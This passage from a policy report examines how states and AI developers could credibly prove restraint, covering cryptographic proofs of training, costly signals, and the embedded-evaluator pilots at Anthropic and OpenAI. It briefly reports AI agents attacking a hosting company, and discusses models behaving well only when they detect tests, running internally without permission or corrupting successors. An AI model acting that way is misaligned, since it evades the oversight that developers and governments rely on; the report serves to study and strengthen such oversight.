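The other obstacle is the time and computation that proofs require. Proving a single use of a model has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than using it, according to the AViD report, although researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers training substantially harder to prove because it takes longer, often involves random choices and requires far more calculation.

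Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a different design could make such proofs practical. The developer would commit to a private description of the training run before it began and to intermediate results during it. Observing the traffic between machines would help show that the proof matches what the chips did. They estimate that a usable version would take about three years to develop and slow training by less than 10 percent, whereas chips designed for verification would take six to ten years. These estimates are for one common type of model and depend on solving thirteen open problems. In the budget above, a slowdown of 1 to 9 percent would cost between $18 million and $158 million a year.

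The statement being proven can reveal a secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that, in an extreme case, the public statement may describe the hidden system so exactly that a reader can reconstruct it. Proving that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations reveals very little, but proving the exact number of parameters and amount of training data discloses both. The time a developer takes to produce a proof can also provide clues, though there are known countermeasures. Even a perfectly secret proof does not hide the data center's location or electricity use.

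### When refusal becomes harder to excuse

If proof becomes less costly and safer, more compliant states will offer it. Suppose the cost of opening is spread evenly among compliant states from 0 to 20. With the earlier model's reward, penalty and false alarm rate, about 43 percent of them open, those with a cost below 8.5. If a new method halves everyone's cost, 85 percent open. Suppose also that an observer initially sees a 30 percent chance that a state is cheating and expects every violator to refuse. If the state refuses, the observer would raise that estimate to 43 percent before the change and 74 percent after it.

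The essay *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* takes this reasoning to its limit, arguing that an institution has no excuse for refusing a method that demonstrably protects every legitimate secret. One of its examples is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after spending billions of dollars of its customers' deposits. FTX had ignored an existing cryptographic method for proving that an exchange held its customers' money.

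Few large exchanges had adopted the method before FTX collapsed, so its absence did not distinguish FTX from exchanges that still had their customers' money. A commenter on the essay also objects that proving cryptocurrency balances is "very, very much easy mode" and that some of the essay's other examples involve too much data for a practical proof. AI training is closer to those harder cases. Until a method has survived serious attempts to break it, a compliant state can reasonably refuse to install a rival's equipment in its most valuable data centers. States with few experts would have that excuse for longer, because they could not check the equipment themselves.

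Lowering the cost of openness can make openness less informative, because the cost falls for violators too. In the illustrative model with weak inspections, the violator had only a 10 percent chance of exposure, but a cost of 7.6 was enough to keep it closed. If the cost falls to 1, the violator gains 6 by opening, so it opens just as the compliant state does. Inspections would then need a detection rate of at least 30 percent to keep it closed. A method that protects secrets by showing inspectors less may lower both the cost and the detection rate. If violators then open too, other governments would learn nothing from a state's decision to open.

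The false alarm rate also matters. Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips one bit and makes a hash fail to match. Governments can neither punish every mismatch nor ignore them all, so he wants the two sides to test the system for common faults first, and to agree on an investigation that attributes each mismatch to either an error or a deliberate violation. That investigation may require more disclosure than the routine checks, so even a compliant state has to plan for that disclosure.

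## What have AI developers opened so far, and what does it prove?

Most voluntary openness about AI comes from companies, not governments. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have offered foreign inspectors access to its data centers or training records, and the United States and China do not appear to have announced a joint step of that kind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest, but companies made the pledges in it. They promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

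A company's openness proves little about its country, because a state's promise to limit training covers every chip under its control, including those held by its armed forces and by companies that allow no outside access. In the earlier example of a state with two million chips, companies holding 90 percent of them could open up completely, and the other 200,000 chips would still be enough for six forbidden runs at once. Outside evaluators mostly study how models behave and whether safeguards work, not how many chips a company has. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, but a compute threshold depends on that information.

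Still, the companies' arrangements show how much access a developer will accept when nobody forces it to, and what it insists on keeping back.

### Four kinds of costly signal

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The paper defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will leave the sender worse off if it fails to keep its word. Two of the four kinds it lists, tying hands and sinking costs, come from Fearon. For example, a government or company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, or sink costs by building test facilities. Strictly speaking, sunk costs don't fit the definition, because the sender bears them even if it keeps its word.

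The other two kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost. Installment costs come in the future, for example when a state accepts continuing verification or has to keep accounting for the chips in its data centers. They work well against future cheating, because others would notice if the state stopped meeting these obligations.

A sender pays reducible costs up front but can recover some of them through its later actions. One of CSET's examples is investment in interpretable AI models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investment costs 10. A developer that uses the results to make more reliable products recovers 7, while one that invests only for show recovers nothing. If being trusted is worth 5 to each of them, only the first will invest.

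CSET also warns that signals can misfire. American statements about "democratic AI" signal a commitment to certain values, but they may alienate partners who do not share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Companies may judge costs differently from governments, and their interests may conflict with their home country's, so a foreign government could misread a company's decision as state policy. Signals sent together can reinforce or contradict one another. CSET suggests that officials include costly signals in simulated crises and in talks with rivals, so that each side learns how the other interprets them.

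### Brundage's case for pilots

*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, which the policy researcher Brundage wrote before the American election of November 2024, calls for urgent work on ways for developers and militaries to show that their AI is benign, meaning that it poses no significant danger to outsiders. A developer would have to show that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves steal its technology, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it is not planning deliberate harm. If its plans changed, others would have to see signs of this early enough to respond. Brundage worries that developers and militaries will cut corners if they cannot tell whether their rivals are taking precautions.

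His plan starts with working out what information outsiders need and tracking chips well enough to rule out large secret projects. It also includes worldwide rewards for people who expose false claims, such as an employee who reveals a secret data center or reports that a laboratory is deceiving auditors about which model they are testing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial fraud. Ideally, the scheme would seldom have to pay, because the expectation of being reported would deter potential violators. It would need to protect the people who come forward and guard against invented reports and leaks of dangerous technology.

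Brundage also wants prominent pilot projects like the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He would begin with companies, and thinks rival militaries may eventually test one another's AI systems. At the time, he judged that no pre-release testing of a company's model had come close to his standard.

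The 2026 arrangements resemble the company pilots he proposed. But none of the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have named is Chinese, so the arrangements do not test whether a rival government would believe the results.

### What Anthropic opened

OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model just before release is too late. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development.

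Companies had already begun to let evaluators see more. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot. METR described the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access".

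On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment team. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, it withholds design details because METR also works with other developers, so they might leak, and because they seldom matter for assessing risk. Anthropic can share them when they do. The six work under an enforceable contract, separately from METR's other staff.

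Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). But METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected, a month before Anthropic announced the terms, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Anthropic describes its openness as voluntary, so it could presumably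 end the arrangement, though it is unclear how much notice it would have to give.

METR's autumn reviews provide some early evidence, although their terms gave Anthropic more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a possible veto, but Anthropic removed nothing. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe was low. As 春夏冬 reports, they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. Unpublished examples had also convinced them that some risks were higher, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public version of its report implied.

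In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. As with South Africa's confidential uranium figures, the public has to trust the inspectors' conclusions without being able to check them.

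### What OpenAI opened

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Amodei in September by promising evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published terms that can be compared with Anthropic's.

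| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| What the company can keep out of print | Information in categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
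| What evaluators can say about limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect the conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It can appeal to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

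*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether models try to subvert the people controlling them. The team can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.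 OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's pledge under the White House accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge. Altman made his pledge in public, so in CSET's terms he had tied his hands. The consequence of falling short has so far been criticism in the press, which OpenAI was evidently willing to accept.

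The Apollo Research and Transluce pilots will end unless they are renewed. A company can simply let such a pilot lapse, but to remove evaluators with open-ended access it would have to revoke that access, which people would notice. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### Would a developer with something to hide accept these terms?

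Suppose a developer has five advanced models and is concealing a serious fault in one of them. Evaluators who examine that model have a 60 percent chance of finding the fault. The developer's chance of exposure is therefore 60 percent if they examine all five models, 24 percent if they examine two chosen at random, and close to zero if the developer chooses the two. In the earlier illustrative model, a violator stayed closed only when its chance of exposure was above 27 percent. This developer would therefore refuse evaluators who could examine three or more models chosen at random, but accept those who could examine only two.

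Anthropic's terms come closer to letting evaluators examine everything. To hide a fault from outsiders who have the same tools as its own risk team, a developer would have to hide it from that team too, or keep the work on systems the team does not use. It could also abuse the exceptions, for instance by passing awkward documents through its lawyers. Evaluators might well notice that something was missing without learning what it was.

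OpenAI's terms would be easier for such a developer to accept, because the company selects much of what Apollo Research and Transluce will see. The right to report refusals partly makes up for this, since a long list of refused requests would worry readers. METR's assignment is also more demanding than the others, because the largest run is an obvious place for serious problems to appear. But a company with valuable secrets and no experience with resident evaluators might reasonably begin with a short trial, so the narrower terms are not good evidence that OpenAI is hiding something.

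The reward for seeming safe matters too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and devoted much of its investor presentation to safety. In the illustrative model, if being believed is worth 30 instead of 10, a violator opens itself to inspection unless its chance of exposure is above 56 percent. Companies with the most to gain from a reputation for safety therefore need the most thorough evaluators.

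Exposure must also have consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Neither METR nor OpenAI's assessors can stop a training run, so any penalty has to come from governments, customers, investors or the company itself. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

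### Hidden models and suspicious ones

Apollo Research points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public can use it. For example, a model with goals its developer did not intend might start running inside the company without permission, or try to corrupt its successor.

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model at OpenAI but cannot publish the results. The board's committee will see them, but other governments and the public will learn only about released models. A rival government that fears a secret military advantage would care most about the internal-only models.

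Evaluators may also get misleading results from a developer that hides nothing, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed how detecting a test affects models' behaviour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model treats 95 percent of its tests as possible tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 1 percent of the tasks it treats as real. In 1,000 tests, it would treat only 50 as real, so evaluators would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing any misbehaviour. If it treated all 1,000 as real, they would almost certainly see some.

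OpenAI is giving Transluce access to models' written reasoning, but this helps only if a model's suspicion appears there. Evaluators inside a company can also search the records of work that models have done for its staff. Apollo Research plans to investigate how models behave during internal use at OpenAI, and METR's team at Anthropic can watch safeguards operate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) draws on experience helping whistleblowers to argue that recent dismissals at OpenAI show the danger of self-policing.

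A dismissal alone does not prove that a company is silencing its staff, because a company that lets evaluators in still has legitimate secrets and may dismiss someone who mishandles them. But a company that wanted to keep its staff from talking to evaluators could give the same reason for firing them.

OpenAI announced its embedded assessors five weeks after Koch's article appeared, so employees may have received the kind of mixed signal that CSET describes. How employees interpret the signal matters more than what OpenAI intended. Suppose 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 95 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 45 percent.

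A state could offer interviews with AI developers' staff as evidence of its restraint, and this is one of the few methods that could start now. But if employees expected to lose their jobs for speaking, inspectors could conclude little from their silence.
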